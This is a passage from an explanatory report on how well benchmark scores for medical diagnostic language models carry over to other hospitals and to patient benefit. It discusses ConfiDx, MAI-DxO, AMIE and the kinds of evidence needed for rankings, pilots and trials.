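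### Moving a model to another hospital

Testing the same model in Boston and elsewhere is the most direct way to find out whether results from Boston apply to other places. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models of 70 billion parameters on 17,057 MIMIC-IV notes. The models, called ConfiDx, had to diagnose the patient and recognise when a note lacked the evidence for a firm diagnosis. The researchers then tested them on new MIMIC-IV notes and on 908 notes from the University of Minnesota.

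| Test notes | Accuracy at recognising uncertainty | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, diseases in the training data | 0.59–0.66 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Minnesota, diseases in the training data | 0.50 on average | 0.57 on average |
| MIMIC-IV, diseases not in the training data | 0.47 on average | 0.50 on average |

Depending on the model, accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower in Minnesota than at the original hospital. It was slightly lower still for unfamiliar diseases at the original hospital, so testing on few conditions can be at least as misleading as testing at a single hospital.

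The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. The Minnesota notes averaged 955 words, compared with 1,640 in Boston, and the researchers capped the number of Minnesota notes per disease, which changed the mix of cases. Both sets were also partly artificial, because the researchers created the "uncertain" notes by removing evidence from complete ones.

Training on MIMIC-IV still helped elsewhere. In Minnesota, it raised the models' diagnostic accuracy by 16 to 19 points. Scores dropped much more in ICD coding, where PLM-ICD did less than half as well on outpatient notes from elsewhere as on notes from MIMIC-III. No standard adjustment converts a Boston score into a score for another hospital, so a hospital has to run the test on its own records.

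### How benchmarks understate ability

The case on the other side starts with the age of the models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested models on very hard published cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests. GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of the cases correctly and o3, a later OpenAI model, 78.6%. SUP-MIMIC was still using GPT-4o in August 2026, so its results could be far below what newer models would achieve. (Part of o3's lead may have come from more testing, since it spent $7,850 per case and GPT-4o $2,745.)

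Many studies also test a model with only a prompt, whereas a hospital could give it guidelines to consult or train it on local cases. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation*, reviewed 35 studies of such methods. Letting a model look up documents raised accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% on one guideline-based task and from 78.9% to 94.7% on another. These gains may be overstated, because the reviewers judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias. The benefits were also inconsistent for larger models that reason before answering. Still, a hospital considering an adapted system learns little from an unadapted model's score.

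Label errors, such as the kidney injuries that coders left out, also lower scores. Hindsight leakage raises them, so a score from an old model on leaky text with incomplete labels could be too high or too low. Nobody can tell which without measuring each effect separately.

Some of the best evidence that models are now good at diagnosis comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied MIMIC-IV's data. Researchers from the hospital and Harvard gave an OpenAI model the records of past emergency patients as they stood at three points between triage and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The model's diagnosis was right or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). This test is more informative than a score against billing codes alone because it compared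 the model with doctors on real emergency cases.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the October announcement of a study in *Science*, reports an even larger lead over doctors. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

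| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. This 33-point gap was smaller than the 47-point gap on the very hard cases.

This is strong evidence that models can do well even when they have to gather information over several steps, which is where the models in MIMIC-CDM failed. The comparison with doctors is less conclusive because the physicians were generalists working alone, while in practice such hard cases would go to specialists or a team. All the cases were simulations, so the study doesn't show how the system would handle a patient who forgets a symptom or a laboratory that loses a sample.

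Much of the diagnostic accuracy of Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, comes from the underlying models. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives the models' scores with and without it. On the hard cases, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, and MAI-DxO added about four points. It raised GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. A hospital with mostly ordinary cases might therefore gain little accuracy from MAI-DxO.

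### What each claim needs

A benchmark result can support a claim about which model is better, whether a model is ready for a supervised pilot, or whether it benefits patients, but each of these claims requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What MIMIC-IV can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B at this task | The same cases and a fair prompt for each model, with a margin of error for the difference | Most of it, for patients like those in Boston |
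| The model is ready for a supervised pilot | Tests on the hospital's own recent records, using only what staff knew at the time, and a review of the worst errors | A first screening |
| The model benefits patients | A trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without it | Almost nothing |

Ranking models is the least demanding use of a benchmark, because some of the benchmark's faults affect all models about equally. Incomplete labels, for example, can lower every score without changing the order. But they distort the ranking if one model has learned the coders' habits and another hasn't, so comparing trained models with prompted ones requires better labels than comparing only prompted models.

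Before a pilot, a hospital can run the model silently, treating patients as usual without showing staff its answers. Microsoft plans something close to this at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to Сизов, patients will receive standard care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO so researchers can compare its advice with the doctors'. Such a study can reveal dangerous advice before anyone acts on it, but it can't show a benefit because the advice doesn't change the patients' care.

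Google has completed a supervised study of AMIE, its medical chatbot. Schaekermann announced the results in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). AMIE took the medical histories of 98 patients while physicians watched every chat, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six. In a sample this small, zero stops is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The result is a reasonable basis for a larger supervised study, but it is not evidence that AMIE is safe without supervision or that it improves care, since the study had no comparison group.

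Trials that could show a benefit are rare. Patel and colleagues cite a count of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which 1,048 used real patient data and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. They also cite a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. A model can do well alone and still fail to help if doctors ignore its good advice or accept its bad advice.

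The ConfiDx study shows how hard it is to turn a model's output into better decisions. Zhou and colleagues had clinicians diagnose 200 MIMIC-IV cases, gave their diagnoses to ConfiDx and let them reconsider after reading its response. The model disagreed with 28 of the clinicians' 38 wrong diagnoses and 14 of their 162 right ones, so two-thirds of its disagreements pointed to a mistake. The clinicians became better at recognising and explaining uncertainty, but their diagnostic accuracy hardly improved. A disagreement can alert a doctor to a mistake without supplying the right diagnosis. To find out whether such alerts help patients, researchers would have to assign some doctors to receive them and others not to, and compare missed diagnoses, delays in treatment and deaths between the groups.
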